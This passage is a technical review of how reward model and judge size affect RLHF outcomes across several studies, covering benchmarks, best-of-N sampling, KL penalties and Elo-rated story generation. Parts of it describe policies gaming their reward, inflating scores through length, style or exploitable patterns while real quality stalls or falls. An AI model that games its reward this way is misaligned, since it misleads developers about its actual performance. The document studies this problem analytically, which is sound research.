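The grader's style preferences offer a different explanation. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models of 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using votes as labels. Larger models were steadily better at spotting flawed answers and recognizing correct ones, but not at predicting subjective preferences, where the 7B and 72B models did about equally well. This was partly because the larger models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and language models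 that labelled the tests favoured long, heavily formatted answers. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of 256 responses from a 7B policy. The 72B model chose shorter responses. It was clearly better on Arena Hard, a benchmark where the grader is instructed to favor concise answers. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction, its advantage appeared only after a correction for length.

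If AlignBench's grader also gives long answers higher scores, the policy trained with the 32B reward model could have written better answers but received lower scores. Rescoring the answers with a correction for length would test this. Until then, the AlignBench result shows that a larger reward model doesn't reliably raise chat scores, but not that it learns human preferences less well.

### Gains from 9B to 200B

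To compare policy sizes, Hou and colleagues kept the reward model and training recipe fixed and averaged the gains on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA. As the policy grew, the average gain fell steadily from 4.4 to 1.9 points with the 32B reward model, and it also shrank with the 200B reward model.

As the policy grew from 9B to 200B, the 32B reward model went from three and a half times the policy's size to less than a sixth of it. Taken alone, this would fit the idea that a reward model must be at least as large as its policy. But the 200B reward model started at 22 times the policy's size and was never smaller than it. If a reward model only had to be as large as its policy, gains under the 200B reward model should have stayed roughly level, but they fell. Something else must explain at least part of the decline.

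A weaker version of the ratio account is still possible. Every increase in the ratio might help, even far above one, in which case gains would decline under any fixed reward model as the policy grows. But then a 32B policy with a 32B reward model should gain as much as a 200B policy with a 200B reward model, because the ratio is one in both cases. Hou and colleagues do not discuss this comparison. They suspect that inaccurate reward models limit RLHF in general, and a 200B reward model can be inaccurate too, since it learned from the same kind of data as the smaller ones.

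In 2026, Raychev and colleagues compared policies in a lower size range, from 0.6B to 8B. They found that the 8B policy reached the highest peak under a judge that reasons before its verdict, but was also the first to decline.

### Was there less room to improve?

The simplest alternative is that the larger policies had fewer mistakes left to correct, but a rough calculation suggests that this explains only some of the decline in gains. The 9B policy averaged 32.3 on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA before RLHF, so it got 67.7% of the answers wrong, and its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of those errors. If the 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points removed the same share, its error rate before RLHF must have been about 29%, for an average score of 71, which is implausibly high for 2024. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for much of that year, scored 76.6 on a sample of MATH and 53.6 on GPQA,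 and LiveCodeBench was harder than MATH for the GLM policy. The 200B policy therefore probably removed a smaller share of its errors than the 9B policy did.

A better test is to replace the reward model with a signal that makes almost no mistakes. Zhenyu Hou, the lead author of the 2024 study, did this with some of the same colleagues in *T1* (Hou, Lv et al., 2025). They rewarded a policy with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and Omni-MATH is a collection of olympiad problems.

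| Policy | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH (500 problems) | GPQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 60.2 → 65.8 | 4.1 → 9.2 | 20.0 → 24.4 | 37.2 → 38.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.2 → 87.4 | 10.3 → 30.5 | 28.5 → 38.6 | 42.3 → 48.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.4 → 92.4 | 24.9 → 50.6 | 34.6 → 49.6 | 49.5 → 56.1 | 14.1 |

Here the larger policies gained more, even though they started from higher scores. On MATH, the 9B policy made 14% fewer errors after training and the 32B policy made 54% fewer. The 9B policy's gain of 5.6 points on MATH was close to the 5.3 that Hou and colleagues obtained in 2024 with a 32B reward model and four responses. This is roughly what one would expect if the learned reward had been good enough for a 9B policy but had held back the larger ones.

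But the comparison has several confounds. The 9B policy belongs to a different model family from the other two, and the 32B policy could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer instead of 10,240. Hou, Lv and colleagues also started from policies that had learned to write long solutions and check them, and sampled 64 responses per prompt.

Experiments within a single model family reduce the first of these problems. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 72B parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, also with a reward for correct answers. They fitted the error rate $L$ of a policy with $N$ parameters after training on an amount of data $D$ with the formulas

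$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $E(N)$ reflects the starting level and $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are constants. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error rate by $2^{-k}$, so a larger $k$ means that training removes a larger share of the remaining errors. The value of $k$ rose with policy size, but the increase became small beyond 32B. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

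A policy can remove a larger share of its errors and still gain fewer points. Removing 8% of a 40% error rate gains 3.2 points, while removing 5% of an 80% error rate gains 4. The results of Tan and colleagues are therefore compatible with some decline in points gained as policies grow. However, their 72B policy scored only about 59% on held-out problems, well below the maximum. At a still larger scale, Ai2's *Tülu 3 405B* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards improved MATH scores by more points at 405B than at 70B or 8B.

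Together these results make it unlikely that large policies have little to gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics. They don't show that a larger reward model would have produced those gains, because a program that checks answers differs from a learned reward model in kind as well as in accuracy.

The choice of prompts also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Hou, Lv and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved in fewer than 30% of attempts, so even their larger policies had plenty of wrong answers to learn from. The 2024 comparison kept the training recipe fixed, and a 200B policy would already have solved many prompts that were useful for a 9B one. If a policy solves a problem half the time, four responses will all be correct in 6% of cases, compared with 66% if it solves the problem 90% of the time.

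When all four answers to a prompt are right, a correctness reward gives them the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. A learned reward model gives them slightly different scores, and the rescaling in the 2024 recipe then stretches these differences to the same spread as differences between right and wrong answers. Some of these differences may reflect better explanations, but many will be noise. Larger policies would get all four answers right more often, whatever the size of the reward model. This could explain why gains fell under the 200B reward model too. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but a run with the 2024 reward models and prompts matched in difficulty to each policy would do so.

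### Training on more than 200,000 prompts

Hou and colleagues also trained on more than 200,000 prompts to see whether extra data would help. The proxy reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and only marginally later.

This is the plateau that the reward-model hypothesis predicts, but the experiment did not test whether a larger reward model would remove it. The published benchmark curves average over runs with different reward model sizes and different numbers of responses. If the 32B reward model kept the policy improving for longer than the 9B one, the averaged curves would not show it. A proper test would plot results for the two reward models separately and continue training until both curves level off.

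The rising reward doesn't identify the cause either. The policy may have been exploiting errors in the reward model or improving at chat, which mathematics and programming tests don't measure.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, found the same failure on a much larger scale. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they increased the number of prompts from one million to six million, but the overall score of a 25B policy stayed at 37.7. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

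The researchers traced much of the problem to the reward. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score above 0.5 if it rated the response higher. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5. The researchers read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score, and that the highest scores tended to go with the worst cases.

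How long training helped depended on the source of the reward:

- On tasks where a program checked the answer, such as running code, scores improved throughout training.
- Where a reward model compared the response with a known correct answer, they improved until about step 2,800.
- Where the reward model had no correct answer to refer to, they improved until about step 2,100 and then fell.

The tasks differ as well as the rewards, and creative writing may level off sooner than programming for other reasons. Still, the comparison is fairly good evidence that reward quality determines how far extra training can go. Shen and colleagues did not vary the size of the reward model, so they can't say whether a larger one would have moved the later peaks.

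They found an easier remedy, which was to add only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest reward scores to the original million. These prompts were harder and less open to exploitation. With this selection, the policy kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the baseline stayed flat. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse. Combined with early training on mathematics and code, the selection improved both the 25B policy and a 150B policy by 1.1 points over ordinary PPO. These gains are over another RLHF run, whereas Hou and colleagues measured gains over the SFT model, so the equal improvements do not contradict the finding that larger policies gain less.

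Extra prompts were much more useful for training the reward model than for training the policy. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with as many as 40 solutions each, and measured how well the models chose among a policy's answers. For a given total number of solutions, more distinct questions worked better than more solutions per question, and performance improved nearly linearly with the number of questions. They advise gathering as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

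### Better at choosing answers than at teaching them

Hou and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N sampling on the four reasoning benchmarks. As N increased, best-of-N scores rose considerably more than the scores of policies trained with N responses per prompt. The reward models could select better answers than the trained policy learned to give, much as Ivison and colleagues had found with a 70B reward model. Hou and colleagues conclude that policy optimization has room for improvement.

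Larger reward models were generally better at best-of-N selection, whether the answers came from GLM or from Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct, so the benefit of size did not depend on the policy and reward model coming from the same family. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, however, choosing from more answers sometimes lowered the score, a sign of reward model errors that appeared even without training the policy.

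The gap doesn't prove that the optimizer is the bottleneck. Best-of-N uses the reward model to pick from several answers to the test question itself, while a trained policy gives one answer and must generalize from other questions. Even an optimizer that got everything possible out of the training prompts might therefore fall short of best-of-N on new ones.

The steadily rising proxy reward also suggests that PPO was not stuck. Late in training, its responses were still getting higher scores from the reward model but no longer improved much on the benchmarks. A more powerful optimizer would probably have raised the reward faster without solving that problem. Hou and colleagues don't report how PPO's proxy reward compared with that of the best-of-N answers, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

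Shen and colleagues found that a full RLHF run only matched taking five responses from the SFT model and keeping the one their reward model ranked highest. Best-of-5 corresponds to a KL distance of just 0.8 nats. The policy's responses to each prompt also became steadily less varied during training, which left smaller differences for the reward model to score. Shen and colleagues found that reward models without a correct answer for reference were poor at distinguishing responses that differed only slightly.

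## Reward models five to ten times larger than the policy: Tülu 2.5 and Nemotron-Cascade

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B policy with a 70B reward model, more than five times its size. The policy did better at grade-school mathematics than one trained with a 13B reward model, but its average over eleven benchmarks barely changed. Two later studies trained 7B policies with reward models or judges of 7B to 72B and found clearer benefits from size, though these also varied greatly between benchmarks. Each comparison varied the reward model's size but kept the policy's size fixed, so the results provide evidence about the first prediction, that a larger reward model helps a given policy, but little evidence about relative size.

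### A 70B reward model for a 13B policy

The policy was the 13B SFT version of Tülu 2, a family of open chat models that Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 2. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models from the 13B and 70B versions on each of two datasets. One was UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. The other combined UltraFeedback with five more datasets, for a total of about 260,000 comparisons. They then used PPO to train the policy against each of the four reward models, with prompts from UltraFeedback. The resulting models are part of the Tülu 2.5 suite.

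| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better response in a fixed set of response pairs. The last column averages six categories that cover all eleven benchmarks.

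The policy averaged 56.8 before PPO, so with UltraFeedback as the preference data, the larger reward model increased the gain from 5.4 points to 6.0. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, where the score rose by five points. That adds only about 0.4 to the average because GSM8K is one of two benchmarks in one of six categories.

With the mixed data, the 70B reward model made almost no difference on GSM8K, but it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.9 points. The larger reward model therefore helped on a different benchmark when the preference data changed. Perhaps the added datasets taught the 70B model more about chat and less about mathematics. Both gains could also be partly due to chance, because the comparison has no repeated runs or error bars.

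Some of these gains may be due to chance. Ivison and colleagues report two averages for the same PPO setup with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, 62.2 in one comparison and 61.7 in another. That 0.5-point gap is nearly as large as the 0.6-point gain from the 70B reward model. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, the five-point improvement amounts to ten more correct answers, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

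A second experiment makes the improvement in reasoning more believable. An 8B policy based on Llama 3 averaged 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. Its score in the reasoning category, which includes GSM8K, rose by 3.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the 13B policy. In both experiments, truthfulness also rose, while factual knowledge and coding fell slightly. Ivison and colleagues recommend the 70B reward model but note, for developers with limited computing power, that the 13B one does almost as well.

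### Which improvements carried over to the policy

The best-of-16 gains and the averages after PPO come from different sets of benchmarks. The researchers measured best-of-16 on only the eight benchmarks that require longer written answers, leaving out benchmarks like MMLU, where a reward model would just be picking an option. The choice of benchmarks could therefore explain part of the difference between the 4.5-point advantage in best-of-16 and the 0.6-point advantage after PPO.

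The table shows the improvement from replacing the 13B UltraFeedback reward model with the 70B one in each of the four categories that both tests cover.

| Category | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +8.2 | +1.9 |
| Coding | +4.7 | −0.4 |
| Instruction following | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Safety | +1.7 | +0.1 |

On average, the larger reward model's advantage fell from 4.2 points in best-of-16 sampling to about 0.75 after PPO.

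The 70B reward model's advantage over the 13B model shrank unevenly between best-of-16 and PPO. On GSM8K it fell only from 6.5 points to 5.0. On BIG-Bench Hard, the category's other benchmark and a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, the 70B model was 9.9 points better in best-of-16, but the category averages imply that it scored about one point lower than the 13B model after PPO. The larger reward model could evidently identify good solutions to these puzzles, but training on UltraFeedback prompts did not teach the policy to produce them.

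The coding scores are harder to interpret because the two tests used different measures. Best-of-16 was scored on whether the one selected program worked, while the policy trained with PPO got credit for a problem if any of its ten attempts succeeded. If a better reward model makes a policy more reliable on its first attempt, the PPO score could miss much of the improvement.

### Prompts unlike the reward model's training data

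A policy trained on general prompts has to transfer what it learns to the math problems in the test. To see how much the prompts matter, Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with three smaller prompt sets: questions from GSM8K's training set, math questions from other datasets, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

When PPO used the GSM8K training questions as prompts, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy's GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62%. Best-of-16 with a 70B reward model reached about 67%. PPO achieved roughly three-quarters of the best-of-16 gain when the training prompts matched the test, compared with a little over half in the main UltraFeedback run. PPO's shortfall therefore came partly from the prompts, and not only from the optimizer or the reward model.

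The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results on the mathematics test with either set of mathematics questions than with UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers suggest that this reward model generalized poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons could make use of the GSM8K questions, which fits the third prediction, that extra prompts help only if the reward model is large enough. But the experiment changed the kind of prompt and did not test whether more prompts of the same kind would help.

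The 70B UltraFeedback reward model also struggled with mathematics questions from other datasets, so its size gave only limited protection. When the researchers replaced some UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding questions, keeping the total number of prompts the same, the average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

The Llama 3 policy did much worse. With the 70B reward model and the mixed prompts, its average was 58.9, 6.9 points lower than with UltraFeedback prompts and below the 61.3 it had before PPO. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The reward model was nearly nine times the size of the policy, but size alone did not prevent the failure. Ivison and colleagues do not explain the drop, but they had seen training collapse in some longer runs, so this may have been a single unstable run.

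NVIDIA had a similar problem while developing *Nemotron-Cascade*. Prompts outside the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable and sometimes made it collapse. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points. The researchers found a 72B reward model more robust to unfamiliar answers, but they still took all their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data and removed those about mathematics and competitive programming. Developers who restrict prompts this way have to collect more comparisons before they can expand the prompt set.

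### Longer answers under a 7B reward model

The NVIDIA researchers also compared four reward model sizes. They made the reward models from the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, and used each to train a 7B policy with the same recipe. The policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, had already undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The largest reward model was about ten times the policy's size.

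The reward models scored similarly on RewardBench, from 92.0 for the 7B model to 95.2 for the 72B model. Differences in their sensitivity to style mattered more during RLHF. The researchers evaluated the policies on Arena Hard, where a language model compares each policy's answers to 500 real user requests with those of a baseline model. They calculated scores with and without style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

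With style control, the 72B reward model produced the best policy. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored substantially higher without style control than with it, so part of its apparent improvement came from style. Its outputs also tended to grow longer during training. Together, these findings are good evidence that the policy exploited a preference for long answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives the Arena Hard scores for the four sizes only in a chart and describes the length curves without showing them, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

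The researchers do give exact scores for three other runs with the 7B reward model, in which they tried to stop training from collapsing. All three had a small KL penalty. In the second, they also averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses no longer counted more than short ones. In the third, they additionally limited how far an extreme reward could pull the policy. Each row shows the best saved version of the policy before training collapsed.

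| Changes to the recipe | Steps | Arena Hard | Arena Hard with style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, equal weight for each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, equal weight, limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Between the second and third rows, the number of steps rose by 400 and the Arena Hard score without style control rose by 2.1 points. But the score with style control fell by 0.8 points, and the AIME 2025 score fell by 2.0. The longer run seems to have improved the style of the answers, or at least their appeal to the grader, without improving their substance. This would be expected if extra training steps have little value under a small reward model, but the evidence is only suggestive because the recipe also changed and the differences are small.

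Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark was also about 3 points higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one, while scores on code benchmarks differed by less than 1 point. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem. The researchers averaged many attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. In the table above, changing only the recipe moved the score by 2 points with the 7B reward model.

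The 72B model may have improved mathematics results without being better at judging mathematical reasoning. It scored only the final answer and explanation, not the long reasoning before them, and the recipe excluded mathematics prompts. The researchers attribute much of the benefit of RLHF for reasoning to shorter, less repetitive outputs, which leave more of the length limit for useful reasoning. A 7B reward model that encourages longer outputs would undo some of that benefit, even if it judged mathematics equally well.

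Developers can also discourage long responses directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, combines an 8B reward model with a penalty proportional to response length. Such a penalty addresses only one known bias, and the policy could still exploit others.

### Tolerance of a weaker KL penalty

A more reliable reward model should allow the policy to move further from its starting point. Ivison and colleagues tested this by varying the KL penalty coefficient. As the penalty weakened, average performance dropped sharply with the 13B reward model but was more stable with the 70B model, whose best average came at a weaker penalty. The main runs therefore used coefficients of 0.0325 for the 70B reward models and 0.05 for the 13B models.

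This agrees with the OpenAI experiments, in which larger reward models reached their peak at greater KL distances. The main runs therefore differed in penalty coefficient as well as reward model size. That is arguably fair, because a single coefficient would have favoured one size over the other, but part of the 70B model's advantage may come from the weaker penalty. Ivison and colleagues point out that a larger reward model may be easier to use, since a poorly chosen coefficient does less harm.

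The coefficients are hard to compare, however, because the researchers did not put the reward models' scores on a common scale. The penalty's effective strength depends on how much reward the policy gains by moving away from its starting point. If the 70B model's scores spread only 65% as widely as the 13B model's, a coefficient of 0.0325 would impose the same relative penalty as 0.05. A difference in scale would therefore shift the best coefficient even if the larger reward model were no more reliable. It would not raise the best achievable score, but the best scores here differ by only 0.6 points, which is too little to rule out this explanation.

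NVIDIA's experience also suggests this. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without a KL penalty or the other measures used in the 7B runs, and adding them did not improve the results. But the researchers tested this on a newer 8B policy, so reward model size was again not the only change.

Even with a larger reward model, longer training hurt some skills. Ivison and colleagues trained the 13B policy for three passes over the UltraFeedback prompts with their best 70B reward model. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but its GSM8K score peaked after one pass. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after only half a pass. The researchers did not publish the same curves for the 13B reward model, so one can't tell whether the 70B model postponed these peaks or merely raised them.

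### Larger judges for a 7B image model

Larger judges helped more consistently when their task was to check answers. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions about high-resolution images. Their system, AutoTool, decides for each question whether to zoom in on part of the image.

Its judge was a general-purpose Qwen2.5 chat model prompted with written instructions, not a reward model trained to score responses. If the policy's answer did not match the reference answer word for word, the judge received the question and both answers and classified the answers as equivalent in meaning or not. A correct answer earned a reward of 0.8, plus a bonus for using the zoom tool appropriately or answering without it. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with judges of four sizes from the same family.

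| Judge | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.6 | 63.0 | 69.1 |
| 7B | 73.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 |
| 14B | 75.1 | 72.1 | 85.9 |
| 32B | 76.0 | 73.3 | 88.0 |
| 72B | 76.9 | 74.0 | 90.1 |

All three benchmarks test perception of small details in large images. Scores rose with every increase in judge size, both overall and on each benchmark's two question types. The results have no error bars, but such a consistent pattern would be unlikely if judge size had no effect.

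The gains shrank quickly as the judge grew. The 7B judge gave about half the improvement of the 72B judge. Doubling the judge from 7B to 14B added more on each benchmark than the fivefold increase from 14B to 72B. On V*, which has 191 questions, the final step from 32B to 72B added four correct answers.

Judge size mattered more than the method the paper introduces. The policy that Ma and colleagues trained with a 72B judge but no zoom tool scored 85.3 on V*, which is 4.8 points below the full system with a 72B judge but 5.2 points above the full system with a 7B judge. The three systems ranked in the same order on both HRBench tests.

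The need for a large judge is a little surprising because the task is so simple. In the examples it is given, the judge has to accept "tan" as equivalent to a full sentence saying that a countertop is tan, and to reject "pink" as equivalent to "blue". Ma and colleagues suggest that small judges give noisier feedback on open-ended answers, which makes it harder for the policy to learn from subtle differences. They do not report how often each judge was wrong. The policy might also have learned to write answers that a small judge wrongly accepts.

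The reward design probably made the judge's mistakes more harmful. When the two modes were used equally, a correct answer after zooming in earned a total reward of about 2.0, and a wrong one about −0.6. The bonus and the penalty both depended on the judge's verdict, so a single wrong verdict changed the reward by 2.6 points instead of 0.8. A 7B judge might do less damage with a simpler reward.

### Why the value of size depends on the benchmark

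The benchmarks used by Ma and colleagues test almost exactly what the judge checked during training, which was whether the policy answered an image question correctly. A more accurate judge can therefore improve those scores directly. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback learn to judge general helpfulness, which affects reasoning and coding scores less directly. A larger reward model may judge helpfulness better without changing anything those tests measure. Averaging can also hide its advantage if the average includes benchmarks such as MMLU, where scores hardly changed under any reward model.

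How answers are graded also matters. GSM8K and AIME require a correct final number, so a long or confident answer earns no credit unless it is right. On Arena Hard without style correction, a policy can gain from style, and a small reward model may be enough to teach that style. If the NVIDIA researchers had looked only at uncorrected scores, they would have overestimated the policy trained with the 7B reward model and so underestimated the value of a larger reward model.

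AlpacaEval poses a different problem for Ivison and colleagues because its grader, GPT-4, also labelled UltraFeedback, so the reward models were trained on judgements from the same model that later graded the policy. This may explain why AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest under the weakest KL penalty, while GSM8K scores fell. The 13B reward model may already have learned most of GPT-4's preferences, leaving the 70B model little to add. That would fit the gain of only 0.6 points with UltraFeedback data, but not the 5.9-point gain with the mixed data. Length is an unlikely explanation for either result because AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for it.

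Even when researchers hold the training data and settings fixed, the choice of benchmark can determine whether a larger reward model looks useful. *PromptEcho* (2026) compares 8B and 32B vision-language models as reward models for an image generator. On GenEval and DPG-Bench, which both test how well images match their prompts, the 32B model led to higher scores, but by different margins. The generator scored 0.82 on GenEval with the 32B model and 0.77 with the 8B one, while its DPG-Bench scores were 87.9 and 87.2 out of 100. The 32B model did better on three of four public measures, but a researcher who had used only DPG-Bench might have concluded that quadrupling the reward model's size made little difference.

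## The 2026 creative-writing experiments: varying judge size and policy size separately

The comparisons with 70B and 72B reward models kept the policy's size fixed, so they could not test whether a larger policy needs a larger reward model. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues varied both sizes, training policies of 0.6B to 8B to write short stories under judges of 0.6B to 14B. A 4B policy continued to benefit as the judge grew past 4B, up to 14B for one kind of judge and 8B for the other. With the judge fixed at 4B, larger policies wrote better stories, but with one kind of judge the largest policy's story quality peaked early in training and then declined.

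### Judges trained on Reddit votes

Stories have no correct answer to check against, so the preference data came from readers. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts. They paired stories with the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as preferred. Older stories have had more time to gather votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the newer story won. About 65% of the winners were also the longer story, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner.

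Raychev and colleagues trained a 32B model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as the gold evaluator. Its verdicts matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold evaluator then labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges, in two versions:

- An answer-only judge reads the prompt and two stories and immediately outputs A or B. It learned by supervised fine-tuning on the gold evaluator's verdicts.
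- A thinking judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. It learned through GRPO, with a reward for each verdict that matched the gold evaluator's.

The two versions differ in training method as well as in format, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The policies, also Qwen3 models, trained with online DPO, a method that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had studied with a language model as the judge. At each step the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the training program discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts. If $y^+$ is the preferred story and $y^-$ the other one, the loss is

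$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Training makes the preferred story more likely and the other one less likely, relative to the starting policy. As in ordinary DPO, a smaller $\lambda$ lets the policy move further. But a separate model judges the stories, and its size can differ from the policy's. The main runs used $\lambda = 0.02$ and lasted about 460 steps, or roughly 90,000 prompts.

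### Two sweeps that cross at 4B

Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold evaluator compared stories from different runs and stages of training. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If two versions of a policy have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the first should win with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

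This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only if the ratings were fitted to the same set of comparisons.

Single ratings are noisy, so except where they refer to a peak, the figures below average the five highest-rated snapshots of each run. The gold evaluator's ratings were also used to select these snapshots, so the averages are somewhat too high for every run.

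Raychev and colleagues ran two sweeps, one varying the judge under a 4B policy and the other varying the policy under a 4B judge. Together the sweeps cover eight of the twenty possible size pairs, each with both an answer-only judge and a thinking judge. The table shows how many Elo points higher the policy scored with the answer-only judge than with the thinking judge. Dashes mark untested pairs.

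| Policy | 0.6B judge | 1.7B judge | 4B judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | – | – | −19 | – | – |
| 1.7B | – | – | +94 | – | – |
| 4B | +24 | +159 | +141 | +25 | +193 |
| 8B | – | – | +243 | – | – |

### Larger judges for a 4B policy

The next table gives the 4B policy's ratings under judges of its own size and larger.

| Judge size | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
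|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

With answer-only judges, the rating rose at each step. The policy trained with the 14B judge would beat the one trained with the 4B judge in about 72% of the gold evaluator's comparisons. A judge 3.5 times the policy's size was therefore still better than one of equal size, as in the OpenAI and GLM experiments.

Thinking judges also helped more at 8B than at 4B, but the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one, by 51 points. Each setting was run only once, so this is weak evidence that the larger judge was really worse. It does show that a larger judge doesn't reliably give a better policy.

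These results are weaker evidence of where training would eventually stop helping. The policy peaked at step 460, the last recorded step, under both kinds of 8B judge, and at steps 430 and 440 under the 14B judges. Longer runs might have changed the order, and the larger judges might only have made the policy improve faster, without raising the best quality it could reach.

A separate experiment with an answer-only judge also suggests that the policies could have improved further with the same judges. Raychev and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.002, and the smallest value gave the highest gold rating. The peak rose from 357 to 1122 on that experiment's own scale. The main runs used $\lambda = 0.02$, which may have restricted the policies more than necessary.

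The 4B thinking judge is a clearer case of a judge reaching its limit. In a smaller, separately rated set of comparisons, the 4B policy's gold rating fell from a peak of 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the judge it was trained against rose from 1808 to 1972. This is overoptimization, and with the 8B thinking judge the gold rating peaked at least 140 steps later. The decline under the 4B judge was uneven, with the gold rating dropping about 76 points in the last ten steps, from 577 at step 450.

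A judge's training also had a large effect. In the same set of comparisons, a 4B policy reached a peak of 961 with a trained 4B answer-only judge, but only 476 with the original Qwen3-4B model as the judge. That 485-point difference is about three times the policy's gain from replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one. The ratio is approximate because it uses ratings from different sets of comparisons.

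### Larger policies under a 4B judge

With a 4B answer-only judge, ratings rose with policy size throughout the range. The 4B policy reached 1467 and the 8B policy reached 1645. These figures are rating levels, whereas the GLM experiments measured gains.

With a 4B thinking judge, the 8B policy also had the highest peak of the four policies, but reached it near step 130. The 4B policy peaked near step 320, and the 1.7B and 0.6B policies peaked near the end of the run. The thinking judge did worse relative to the answer-only judge as policy size increased. It was slightly better for the 0.6B policy but 243 points worse for the 8B policy.

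The size ratio can't explain the early peak by itself, although such a peak is roughly what one would expect if a strong policy outgrows a weak judge. With the answer-only judge, which was also half its size, the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450. Something about the thinking judge made it less suitable for a large policy.

The early peak also seems to conflict with the 2022 finding that a 1.2B and a 6B policy peaked at almost the same KL distance. But the new result counts training steps, and two policies can cover different distances in the same number of steps. Suppose that $d$, the square root of the KL distance, grows in proportion to the number of steps $s$, as it roughly did in the OpenAI runs. If the policy moves at speed $v$, then

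$$d = vs, \qquad s^* = \frac{d^*}{v}$$

where $s^*$ is the step at which it reaches the peak distance $d^*$. Two policies with the same $d^*$ will peak at different steps if one moves faster. To peak at step 130 instead of 320, the 8B policy would have to move about 2.5 times as fast as the 4B one. Its KL distance after equal numbers of steps would be about six times as large.

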